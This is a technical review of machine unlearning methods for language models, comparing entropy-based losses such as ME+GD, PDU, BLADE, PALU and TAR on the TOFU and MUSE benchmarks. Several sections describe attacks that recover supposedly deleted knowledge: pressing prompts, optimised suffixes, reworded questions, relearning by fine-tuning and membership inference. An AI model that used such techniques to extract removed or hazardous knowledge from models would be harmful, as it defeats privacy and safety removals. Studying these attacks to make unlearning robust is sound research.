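This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that is a thousand times less likely than before still has a weight of 0.67. If each token of a 30-token answer has become ten times less likely, the weight is 0.002 and training on that answer has practically stopped. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On forget10, NPO with an added retain loss was the only method they tested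 that reached a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility.

NPO makes the right answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. An entropy loss does specify this.

### The ME+GD loss

Yuan and colleagues call their method ME+GD, for maximising entropy plus gradient descent. They join each question and answer in the forget set into one text of T tokens. If P_t is the model's prediction for token t and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, the forget loss is the average over these texts of

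(1/T) Σ_t KL(P_t ‖ U),

and the full objective is

α × (forget loss) + (average of −log p(y|x) over the retain set).

With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each KL term is at most log 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats.

The weight α sets the strength of forgetting relative to ordinary training on the retain set. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for the standard TOFU tasks, 0.5 for real people and 1 for a long series of requests. On TOFU, values below 0.1 left more of the forget set intact, while larger values made little difference except for a slight loss of utility on forget01.

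Most earlier methods computed the forget loss only on the answers. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with ME+GD, performance on the retain set became less stable, so they kept the questions in the forget loss. However, the retain loss covers only answers, so nothing in the objective protects the model's ability to predict the wording of other questions, though few users would notice if that ability got worse.

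### Should a model that has forgotten look untrained?

Yuan and colleagues rejected the retrained model as a target partly because the model they used as a stand-in for it made up answers to 74% of the forget-set questions. For example, it said the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa were a makeup artist and a research scientist, when they were a civil engineer and an unemployed mother. If this happened to a real person, they couldn't tell whether the company had botched the deletion or the model was hallucinating. Other people might also believe the falsehood, and the person might have to publish the truth to correct it.

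The 74% figure is weaker evidence about retrained models in general. The stand-in had just been fine-tuned on confident answers about 180 invented authors, with no examples of admitting ignorance, so it had in effect learned to answer any such question. A chat model better trained to say "I don't know" might invent less. A refusal is also as free of false claims as gibberish and easier to read, so the risk of falsehoods is not a reason to prefer gibberish. Yuan and colleagues also propose a refusal method, IDK+AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" about the forget set while penalising such refusals on the retain set.

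The uniform target is easier to define than a retrained model's behaviour, but a model that matches it perfectly always fails TOFU's test. If every token has probability 1/K, every answer has the same length-corrected probability, right or wrong, and R is exactly 1 for every question. For a retrained model, R varies because some false answers sound more plausible than others. The test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This gap is always at least one half between a distribution concentrated at 1 and one with no values at exactly 1. With the 40 questions of forget01, a gap of one half already gives a p-value below 0.0001.

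Maini and colleagues expected a network with random weights to pass, but the p-values they obtained for it ranged from 0.0005 on forget01 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on forget10. ME+GD passed only briefly. After one epoch on forget10, the model still recited the right answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents word for word. After the second, its output was gibberish and forget quality was 0.29, which counts as a pass. After the fifth, the output was still gibberish, but forget quality had dropped to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

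Yuan and colleagues conclude that forget quality is a poor guide because it doesn't measure the text a user would see. It is also doubtful because the original pretrained Llama, which had not been trained on any of the authors' biographies, failed on forget10 with a p-value of 0.003. The test evidently detects whether a model has been fine-tuned on the other 180 biographies as well as whether it has information about the missing 20.

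Their criticism of NPO is only partly convincing. On forget01, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.92, but its word overlap with the true answers was 0.42, which they interpret as insufficient unlearning. But their stand-in scored 0.41 on forget10, so an overlap of 0.42 may not mean that the model retained knowledge. A sample from forget10 is better evidence that it did. When asked for the books of the invented author Takashi Nakamura, the NPO model named two of the four real titles, "The Breath Between Waves" and "The Echo of Unspoken Love", which a clean model could hardly have guessed.

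ME+GD imitates an untrained network only in its outputs, and only for some inputs. An untrained network is uninformative about every author, but the unlearned model has to produce flat predictions for 20 authors and correct answers for 180 others, so its weights must contain something that separates the two groups. Like other flat predictions, gibberish could then reveal who had asked to be forgotten, unless the model also produced it for every unfamiliar name, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, that gibberish makes it obvious that unlearning has taken place.

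### Scores on the invented authors

Yuan and colleagues use six scores, each between 0 and 1. Three come from TOFU: word overlap, the probability of the right answer, and a score based on the truth ratio. The other three are:

- *Token diversity*, which is low when the output repeats itself. They call it "token entropy", but it describes the written text, not the uncertainty of the model's predictions.
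- *Cosine similarity* between the meaning of the output before and after unlearning, as measured by a separate language model.
- *Entailment*, the share of questions for which another model judges that the output and the true answer agree. On the TOFU forget set, this means that a reader could infer the true answer from the output.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of all six scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a single score near zero brings the result close to zero. Forget efficacy is 1 minus the arithmetic mean of five scores on the forget set, excluding token diversity. The table gives both after five epochs.

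| Method | forget01: utility / forget efficacy | forget05: utility / forget efficacy | forget10: utility / forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + GD | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |
| NPO + GD | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| ME+GD | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |

Zare Zade and colleagues report that the model's utility was about 0.76 before unlearning, so ME+GD reduced it very little. ME+GD also had the highest forget efficacy on every task. Gradient ascent was erratic, with a utility of zero on forget05 and 0.56 on the larger forget10.

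The comparison with IDK+AP is the best argument for the entropy loss. On forget10, the IDK+AP model refused and almost never revealed a true answer in its text (entailment was 0.02), but it still gave the right answer an average probability of 0.70 per token. With ME+GD, that probability was only 0.01, so the training changed more than the first words of the reply.

Forget efficacy is highest when the output does not resemble the truth at all. The stand-in's word overlap of 0.41 would limit its forget efficacy on forget10 to 0.92 even if its other four scores were perfect. ME+GD scored 0.95, so by this measure it had forgotten the authors better than a model that had never encountered them.

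Zare Zade and colleagues changed the forget efficacy measure by dropping cosine similarity, adding token diversity, and using the harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean. ME+GD's score then fell to 0.75 on forget01, 0.70 on forget05 and 0.46 on forget10. Their own method scored between 0.78 and 0.82. It trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding text, which makes facts harder to recall but leaves grammar mostly intact. They reverse the KL divergence in ME's loss, writing it as KL(U ‖ P_t), but ME's utility scores are within about a point of the original ones, so the lower efficacy probably comes from the new measure rather than a different version of the method.

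Whether readability should count depends on the goal. When asked about Nakamura's books, the ME+GD model repeated one Cyrillic letter, which reveals nothing about them. A network with random weights similarly repeated the Portuguese word "depois". But a retrained model would have written a normal sentence, and a company could hardly offer customers a product that answers by repeating a single letter or word.

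### One request after another

Companies would receive deletion requests over time, so Yuan and colleagues also ran the TOFU tasks in sequence. They removed 1% of the authors ten times, 5% ten times, or 10% nine times, and treated all authors not yet forgotten as the retain set. ME+GD kept its utility high in all three sequences, even after removing 90% of the authors. IDK+AP's utility held up in the first sequence but was close to zero by the end of the third. Performance fell mainly on questions about real authors and world facts, and adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

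Under NPO, the model's utility collapsed within a few successive requests to forget 1% of the authors, although NPO had preserved utility after a single request to forget 10%. The cause seems to be that p_0 came from the previous unlearned model instead of the original one. Always taking p_0 from the original model stabilised training, but a company would then have to keep a copy of that model, which still contained everyone's data.

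When Zare Zade and colleagues repeated these sequences, they measured forgetting only on the authors in the current request, so their score can't show whether the authors removed first become recoverable again during later rounds of training on similar biographies.

### Real people in Llama-3

Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge that a model had before any fine-tuning on invented authors. They chose 20 real people, such as the film director Dario Argento, about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned a lot. They asked the model 20 questions about each person and used its answers as the forget set. They used another 20 people as the retain set and 20 more to measure utility. TriviaQA tests general knowledge with short questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

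| Method | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent + GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| NPO + GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

After NPO+GD, the model could no longer answer TriviaQA questions at all, while ME+GD lowered its score by only two points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA suffers most because its short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. If so, the other methods partly removed the model's ability to answer short questions, while ME+GD limited the forgetting much more closely to the 20 people.

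ME+GD's utility on other people still fell from 0.61 to 0.49, but the entropy loss may not be the cause. In separate runs that trained only a small number of added weights, Yuan and colleagues included a control that used only the retain loss, and its utility was 0.48, compared with 0.46 for ME+GD. Most of the drop in those runs therefore came from fine-tuning on the 20 retained people rather than from forgetting the others.

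In Zare Zade and colleagues' version of this test, ME+GD had a forget efficacy of only 0.48. The score was low only because token diversity was 0.16; the harmonic mean of the other four scores is 0.93. The result confirms that the answers were unreadable, but it is not evidence that the model was still revealing the facts.

### The attacks that Yuan and colleagues didn't run

All of these scores come from a model's text or its output probabilities. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a probe on the hidden layers or try relearning or extraction attacks. They also scored forgetting on the same questions they had used for unlearning. For the real people, they compared the output with new reference answers but didn't reword the questions. This gap is important because rephrasing had recovered more than a quarter of the facts that Patil and colleagues deleted from GPT-J with an entropy loss. The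 experiments show that ME+GD suppresses answers to familiar questions with little damage elsewhere, but they don't show whether it erases any information.

Some runs used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the existing layers. On forget05, ME+GD with LoRA had a forget efficacy of 0.93 and a utility of 0.74, nearly identical to its scores when it trained the whole network. But LoRA left every original weight unchanged, so removing the added matrices would fully restore the model's answers about the ten forgotten authors without retraining.

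Training the whole network might remove more, but Yuan and colleagues' scores can't show whether it did. Other researchers have since run relearning attacks on TOFU. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) found that NPO applied to all the weights did not withstand fine-tuning on a fifth of the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single epoch on the forget set weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a competing one.

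## Limiting the entropy loss by constraints, thresholds and token choice

ME+GD, the loss that Yuan and colleagues used on TOFU's invented authors, flattens the model's prediction over the whole vocabulary at every token of the forget set, for as long as training lasts. A single fixed weight balances it against the retain loss, although the right balance may change during training. Three later methods limit the flattening. PDU sets a maximum for the retain loss, BLADE stops flattening the prediction for a token once it is uncertain enough, and PALU flattens the probabilities of only some candidate tokens at a few positions in each answer.

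### News articles and Harry Potter

TOFU's texts are short and artificial, so researchers also test these methods on longer, real ones. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides two such tests for seven-billion-parameter models. In the News test, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles, and the retain set is other BBC articles. In the Books test, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. As with TOFU, the retrained model is a base model fine-tuned on only the retain set.

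Two scores measure forgetting, both as word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The model continues a passage from its opening words to test verbatim memory, and answers questions about the text to test knowledge. Questions about the retain set measure what the model has kept. The model trained on the novels scored 1.00 for verbatim memory and 0.59 for knowledge, and the model retrained without them still scored 0.14 and 0.29.

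Lee and colleagues tested eight methods, none of which used an entropy loss. Gradient ascent and NPO reached zero on both scores when used without a retain loss, but those models could no longer answer questions about the retain set either.

### A loss on the logits

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, call their method primal-dual unlearning (PDU). If z_1, …, z_V are the logits for one token of an answer, its forgetting loss is

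(max_k z_k − (1/V) Σ z_k)²,

the squared margin between the largest logit and the average one. The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal, which makes the prediction uniform.

They avoid the softmax because computing it over a large vocabulary takes a lot of compute and can be numerically unstable, whereas the margin requires only a maximum and a mean. Another reason is that the gradient of KL(U ‖ p) shrinks as the prediction approaches uniform, which can slow the last part of training.

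Contrary to the paper's claim, the margin loss's gradient also fades, but it starts from a much larger value. Suppose one logit exceeds all the others by a small amount δ. The gradient of KL(U ‖ p) on that logit is about δ/V, while the gradient of the margin loss is about 2δ. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the margin loss's gradient is about 256,000 times larger. The margin loss also has its largest gradients on memorised tokens, where the gradient of KL(p ‖ U) is almost zero.

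A small margin guarantees that no token is likely. If the margin is at most δ, no token can have a probability above

1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−Vδ/(V − 1))).

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a margin of 5 limits each token's probability to 0.12%, while a margin of 10 allows up to 15%. The guarantee doesn't cover the ranking of the tokens.

### A budget for the retain loss

PDU minimises the forgetting loss while keeping the retain loss at or below a budget ε. Entesari and colleagues suggest setting ε slightly above the original model's retain loss. They argue that the original model already does well on the retain set, so training only has to keep that performance from getting worse. Trying to improve it leads to overfitting and makes forgetting harder.

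To enforce the budget, PDU minimises

L_forget + λ (L_retain − ε)

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (L_retain − ε)).

The multiplier λ stays fixed for the first few epochs. After that, it grows while the retain loss is over budget and shrinks while the loss is under budget. If λ reaches zero, the retain loss no longer affects the weights until that loss exceeds the budget again.

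For convex losses, this procedure solves the constrained problem exactly. The margin loss is convex in the logits but not in the network's weights, so this guarantee does not apply to language models. The budget also limits only the average loss on training text, and a model can stay close to it while getting worse at answering questions. On MUSE News, PDU lowered Llama-2 7B's score on retained knowledge from 0.56 to 0.40. Simple gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered it only to 0.48, but forgot somewhat less.

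PDU did much better on TOFU. After forgetting 10% of the authors, Llama-3.2 3B had a utility of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the retrained model. Its forgetting score was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model. This score is the harmonic mean of the truth ratio, 1 minus the probability of the right answer, and 1 minus the word overlap with it, so a model can outscore the retrained one by making the right answers unusually unlikely. A language model judge rated PDU's fluency at 7.8 out of 10 and the retrained model's at 9.7. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower rating to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

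### Stopping at 70% of the maximum entropy

*BLADE* keeps entropy as the loss but gives it a stopping point. For N tokens with predictions p_t, the forgetting loss is

(1/N) Σ_t max(0, τ log V − H(p_t)).

Once a token's entropy reaches the fraction τ of its maximum, its loss and gradient are zero. The unclamped loss would keep changing the weights to flatten the prediction further, and the model also uses those weights on the retain set.

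The paper uses τ = 0.7. For a vocabulary of 128,000, log V is 11.76 nats, so the threshold τ log V is 8.23 nats, the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 3,760 tokens.

The threshold applies to the entropy of the whole prediction and doesn't limit the probability of any single token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary, the entropy is 8.29 nats and the loss is zero, even though the right token is still by far the most likely. This can't have happened often in the experiments, since the average probability of the right answers fell to 0.002 when Llama-3.2 1B was trained to forget 1% of TOFU's authors.

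BLADE trains only LoRA matrices, with about 0.2% as many parameters as the network has. Each round of training has two parts:

1. Three quick steps on the retain set repair damage from the previous round.
2. One slower step lowers the forgetting loss, subject to a budget for the retain loss as in PDU.

Forgetting is the more destructive of the two tasks, so the method never takes several forgetting steps in a row without a repair.

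BLADE also changes how the multiplier λ moves. It rises by 0.1 times the amount by which the retain loss exceeds the budget, but falls only a tenth as fast when the loss is below the budget. For example, an excess of 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, and ten steps at 0.5 under the budget cancel the rise. The slow decline is meant to prevent the repeated swings in retain loss that occurred with PDU. The paper's claim that a violation "permanently ratchets" the protection is too strong, since λ declined in one privacy test because the model met its budget early.

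The budget still has to be chosen for each benchmark. BLADE sets it to 0.85 times the initial average retain loss on TOFU, which requires the loss to fall, and to 3.2 times that loss on MUSE, which allows it to more than triple.

### What each restriction contributes

*BLADE* compares the two methods with retraining on both benchmarks. The table gives averages over five runs for the two unlearning methods.

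| Model | TOFU 1%, Llama-3.2 1B: utility / answer probability / word overlap | MUSE Books: retained / forgotten knowledge / verbatim memory | MUSE News: retained / forgotten knowledge / verbatim memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.597 / 0.166 / 0.414 | 0.687 / 0.303 / 0.145 | 0.552 / 0.324 / 0.204 |
| PDU | 0.602 / 0.186 / 0.313 | 0.372 / 0.139 / 0.129 | 0.508 / 0.525 / 0.092 |
| BLADE | 0.599 / 0.002 / 0.038 | 0.638 / 0.089 / 0.000 | 0.490 / 0.545 / 0.211 |

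On Books, BLADE kept most of the retained knowledge and PDU lost almost half of it. On News, both methods left far more of the knowledge they were meant to remove than retraining did. BLADE's score of 0.545 is not much below the 0.64 that Lee and colleagues measured before unlearning. The paper suggests that News is harder because its forget and retain sets come from the same source and share much of their vocabulary.

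An ablation on Books changed one part of BLADE at a time. The combined score is the harmonic mean of retained knowledge, 1 minus forgotten knowledge, and 1 minus verbatim memory. Each row is a single run.

| Version of BLADE | Combined score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.823 | 0.658 |
| No repair steps | 0.819 | 0.631 |
| Unclamped entropy (τ = 1) | 0.780 | 0.604 |
| Forgetting in the quick steps, repair in the slow one | 0.506 | 0.651 |
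| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 0.459 | 0.306 |
| No retain budget or penalty | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| PDU's margin loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The clamp raised the score from 0.780 to 0.823, a modest gain but larger than the standard deviation of 0.01 between runs of the full method. Without the clamp, the model was worse at both retaining and forgetting. The repair steps made no clear difference here, though they helped consistently on News. The retain constraint and LoRA mattered much more than the clamp or the repair steps.

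The margin loss's result of zero doesn't come from a fair test, because the other settings had been chosen for clamped entropy. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, the clamped loss can't exceed 7.3. The margin loss is 400 when the largest logit is 20 above the average, so it could easily overwhelm the same retain penalty. Entesari and colleagues call their margin loss bounded, while *BLADE* calls it unbounded. It has a lower bound of zero but no upper bound.

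The methods differ most when the forget set grows. On MUSE's ordinary News set, PDU had a higher combined score than BLADE, 0.577 against 0.544. PDU's score fell to 0.005 on a larger version with 3.3 million tokens to forget, about four times the usual number. It also fell to 0.02 after two successive deletion requests. BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 on the larger set and through four successive requests.

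The paper credits the bounded loss, the LoRA matrices and the slow-falling multiplier together, and its stress tests don't separate their effects. LoRA alone may account for much of the difference. PDU trained the whole network, and when BLADE did the same on Books, its retained knowledge fell to 0.306, below PDU's 0.372.

### Flattening 5,000 tokens at three positions

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) restricts the loss to the parts of an answer that reveal the sensitive information. For example, in a TOFU answer stating that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, only "florist" and "game developer" are sensitive. Sensitive tokens make up about 27.5% of the answers in the forget set that covers 5% of the authors.

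PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning) uses a language model to mark the sensitive spans, which the researchers then check by hand. It flattens the predictions for the first three tokens of each span and applies no loss to any later tokens in the span. For ordinary words such as "father was a", a KL loss keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

At each chosen position, PALU takes the K tokens that the original model considered most likely and minimises

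(1/K) Σ_{i in top K} (z_i − c)².

The target c is the current average of all the logits, and K is 5,000 in the main experiments.

Flattening several candidates addresses a weakness of gradient ascent, which lowers only the right token's logit. If the right token has a probability of 0.90 and a synonym has 0.08, removing the right token and rescaling the rest gives the synonym 0.08/0.10 = 0.80. The model then expresses the same fact in another word. Flattening the leading candidates together removes the synonym's advantage too. The least likely tokens almost never appear in the output, so Zhai and colleagues argue that flattening them uses computation and reduces fluency for no benefit.

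The argument for choosing only the first few positions is that a language model writes one token at a time, so once it has begun a different name, the rest of its answer follows from that name. This only holds if the model writes the opening itself. PALU applies no forgetting loss to the later tokens of a long name, so someone who knows how the name begins could supply that part and ask for the rest. Zhai and colleagues don't test this.

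They do show that token position matters. When Llama-2 7B forgot 5% of TOFU's authors, applying the loss to three random tokens gave a forget quality of 0.11, applying it to all tokens gave 0.63, and applying it to the first three gave 0.71. Anything above 0.05 passes TOFU's test. Utility was 0.603, 0.609 and 0.624, in the same order, compared with 0.627 for the retrained model. PDU failed on this model, with a forget quality of 0.002 and a utility of 0.511. On Llama-3.1 8B, PDU passed with a forget quality of 0.52, while PALU reached 0.92. The gap between two passing scores is weak evidence that one method forgets better.

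The evidence for restricting the vocabulary is less convincing. With K = 1, utility collapsed to about 0.0001. Zhai and colleagues attribute the collapse to probability moving to synonyms, but that would only explain why the model failed to forget, not why it failed on everything else. On Llama-2 13B, flattening 5,000 tokens gave a utility of 0.572, and flattening the whole vocabulary gave 0.585. Forget quality was 0.50 and 0.39 respectively, and both scores pass. Flattening the rest of the vocabulary evidently didn't damage a model of this size.

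PALU doesn't make the whole prediction uniform either. If the top 5,000 logits all equal the overall average, the other 27,000 logits in Llama-2's vocabulary must have the same average. Unless those are all identical, some lie above it, and a previously unlikely token now ranks first. This would explain why the word "everybody's" appears in sample answers exactly where the sensitive span should begin. Asked about the florist, the model wrote that the father "was a everybody's friend", and it introduced another author as "everybody's favorite science fiction writer".

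The answers are still far more readable than ME+GD's repeated letters, because PALU preserves the ordinary words. But those words also come from the deleted text. When asked about one writer's influences, the model reproduced most of the original sentence and replaced the names at the end, while the retrained model worded its answer quite differently. PALU therefore protects the facts marked as sensitive, but not the text as a whole.

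### Going below the retrained model

On TOFU 1%, the retrained 1B model gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.166, and BLADE gave them 0.002. BLADE's combined score for TOFU rewards any reduction in probability and word overlap, so BLADE scored higher than the retrained model (0.808 against 0.655). PDU scored only 0.690, although its probability of 0.186 was much closer to the retrained model's.

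A clean model still predicts many words of the answers correctly, because it has learned how biographies are usually written. If an unlearned model's predictions were much worse for one author than for other unfamiliar authors, the difference would reveal that this author had been deleted. The gibberish that ME+GD produces could reveal the same thing.

MUSE measures this with a membership inference attack that scores how well the model predicts each text. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a forgotten text above an unseen one, with 0.5 for guessing. The privacy score is

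PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model,

expressed as a percentage. Lee and colleagues orient the attack so that a strongly negative score means the model still predicts the forgotten text too well. A large positive score means that it predicts the text abnormally badly, and they count this as a leak too. Their target is a score between −5% and 5%. On News, NPO with a retain loss went from −99.8% before unlearning to +105.8%, so it replaced one sign of membership with another.

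*BLADE* reports scores of +88.4%, +50.5% and +56.5% after forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU's authors, and interprets positive values as "no membership leakage". It acknowledges that a high positive score nominally means over-unlearning, but argues that the method's good performance on retained data shows "clean forgetting rather than model degradation".

A model can work perfectly on retained data and still make the deleted examples stand out. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of +88.4% corresponds to an AUC of 0.94. This conversion is approximate because the score combines several attacks, but it suggests that forgotten examples are easy to distinguish from unseen ones. PDU's +4.9% on the 5% task is the only result in the same table that falls within Lee and colleagues' target range.

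Zhai and colleagues describe their own overshoot more cautiously. They orient the AUC the other way, so the original model scores 1.0. On Llama-3.1 8B, a loss-based attack scored 0.14 after PALU and 0.36 for the retrained model. They say PALU prioritizes strong suppression over matching the retrained model, so forgotten examples may become less likely than ordinary unseen text. An attacker who reversed the rule would rank 86% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the retrained model.

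On MUSE Books, PALU left the opposite trace. It scored 0.290 on forgotten knowledge, close to the retrained model's 0.303, and 0.616 on retained knowledge, against 0.687. But its PrivLeak was −55.8%, almost the same as the −57.3% before unlearning, probably because PALU leaves most words of the novels as predictable as before and the attack uses all of them. A model can therefore answer questions like a retrained model and still reveal what it was trained on.

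### One epoch of relearning

BLADE resists attacks that only change the question. The paper tests Llama-3.2 1B with reworded questions, two prompts that press the model to answer, and optimised suffixes. The score for reworded questions is a harmonic mean of utility and three measures of non-disclosure. BLADE scored between 0.846 and 0.851, and PDU scored between 0.827 and 0.846. BLADE's scores are close to 0.857, which is what a model with a utility of 0.6 would score if it disclosed nothing.

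One of the two pressing prompts tells the model not to apologise, and the other tells it to begin by saying that it knows the answer. An attack counts as successful if the word overlap with the true answer exceeds 0.5. The table also includes SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model.

| Method | Pressing prompts: success after forgetting 1% / 5% / 10% (%) | Optimised suffix: success after forgetting 1% / 5% / 10% (%) |
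|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 2.5 / 2.2 / 2.6 | 0 / 8 / 8 |
| PDU | 8.7 / 6.2 / 2.6 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
| SimNPO | 50.0 / 54.7 / 52.6 | 28 / 28 / 16 |

The suffix attack optimised 20 tokens for 200 steps. It used only 25 questions, so 8% is two answers. The differences between BLADE and PDU on that attack are too small to matter.

Neither method's forgetting survived fine-tuning. An appendix to *BLADE* reports a relearning attack on the unlearned 1B and 3B models for all three forget sets. Each model was trained on its forget set for one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a single random seed. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%. The paper's main results include the scores before the attack, but it reports only these average drops, not the scores after each attack.

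| Method | Before, 1B: 1% / 5% / 10% | Before, 3B: 1% / 5% / 10% | Average before | Average drop | Implied average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 0.808 / 0.800 / 0.803 | 0.846 / 0.842 / 0.836 | 0.82 | 69% | about 0.25 |
| PDU | 0.690 / 0.740 / 0.797 | 0.742 / 0.843 / 0.857 | 0.78 | 61% | about 0.30 |

SimNPO scored about the same as this 0.25 on the 1B model without any relearning (0.24 to 0.26), and it had barely forgotten anything, still giving the right answers a probability of about 0.85. So BLADE's models probably recovered most of the deleted answers, unless the fine-tuning also damaged their utility, which would lower the combined score.

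Recovery after one epoch suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, especially since the smallest forget set has only 40 questions, so the attack involved very little training. With BLADE, the knowledge is certainly still there, because removing the LoRA matrices would restore the original model, as in ME+GD's LoRA runs. But the attack trained the model on the same answers it then tested, and the paper reports no retrained control, so the 69% drop doesn't measure how much old knowledge came back. The result may also depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

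The paper attributes this to training that pushes the model only far enough to remove traces of the forget set from its token predictions, with no safety margin against an attacker who changes the weights. It proposes adding an adversarial objective to the forgetting step, for example by setting each token's entropy threshold according to how entangled the token is with the retained data.

PDU lost almost as much even though it has no threshold that stops training early, so this explanation does not seem to cover both methods. A simpler explanation is that both losses act only on the output. Fine-tuning can reverse the flattening of the predictions, while an attack that changes only the prompt has to work against it.

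Entesari and colleagues had suggested another cause, warning that pushing the forgetting loss below the retrained model's level could make relearning easier because the forgetting would be uneven. They didn't test relearning, but BLADE's results fit the warning. BLADE overshot the retrained model further than PDU on the smallest forget set and lost slightly more on average. But this compares only two methods, which use different losses and only one of which uses LoRA, so it can't show whether overshooting was the cause.

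## Keeping entropy high after fine-tuning

One epoch of fine-tuning undid most of the forgetting that PDU and BLADE had achieved. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that input and output filters can't protect an open-weight model. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so the removal has to survive any training other people do later.

Two methods from 2024, SOPHON and TAR, try to achieve this by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training.

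### SOPHON on image classifiers

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trains an image classifier for release that is meant to work on its original task but be hard to adapt to a restricted one, such as inferring sexual orientation from photographs. Training alternates between two parts. The first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the restricted images for 50 steps, computes a suppression loss after each step, and updates the weights the copy started from to lower the sum of these losses. The second is ordinary training on the original task.

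One of their suppression losses is KL(U ‖ p), averaged over the restricted images. The other, −log(1 − p_y), lowers the probability of the true label y, so it needs labelled images. They avoided plain gradient ascent on the cross-entropy because it sometimes made training diverge.

In the main experiment, the original task was to recognise ten kinds of object and the restricted task was CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the SOPHON model reached 15.2%. SOPHON lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. The results don't include separate scores for each of SOPHON's losses, so they can't show how much the uniform target contributed.

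Deng and colleagues also froze the network and trained only a new last layer, in effect a linear probe. Its accuracy was 10.4%, about the same as guessing. But the useful features probably survived. With optimisers that rescale small gradients, fine-tuning the whole network for 50 epochs raised accuracy to between 75% and 79% in two of three cases, at least ten points above training from scratch. The starting weights must have helped, which is unsurprising because the original task needs similar features. SOPHON made the model slow to adapt, and at 50 epochs an attacker had to train for about ten times as long as when training from scratch.

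### TAR's two stages

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), is designed to remove knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The first stage installs a safeguard called Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point along those vectors, while a language-modelling loss preserves performance on other text. The safeguard hides the knowledge but doesn't resist fine-tuning.

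The second stage has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. At intervals along the way, TAR computes the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on a separate batch of hazardous text. The outer loop then changes the starting weights θ to minimise

λ_TR × (average of −H after the simulated attack) + λ_retain × (retain loss).

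The first term is KL(p ‖ U), up to a constant. The retain loss is the usual prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the second stage.

TAR uses a first-order approximation because an exact gradient would have to account for how each change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical with eight billion parameters. If the attack moves the weights from θ to θ + δ, TAR treats δ as fixed, computes the entropy gradient at θ + δ, and applies it to θ. The outer loop repeats this 750 times.

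### Why raising the attacker's loss didn't work

An earlier method reversed the attacker's objective, raising the cross-entropy that fine-tuning tries to lower. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this in the outer loop, the simulated attacker's loss rose only at the first step and then fell quickly. With the entropy loss, it eventually stayed high at all 64 steps.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very large loss at the first step can outweigh low losses at all the later ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in this comparison. Another possible reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong. If it gives one irrelevant token a probability of 0.9999 everywhere and the correct token 0.00001, the cross-entropy is 11.5 nats. The attacker's first update lowers the irrelevant token's probability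 at every position, and the suppressed information can reappear. The entropy loss doesn't reward such confident predictions, because they have almost no entropy.

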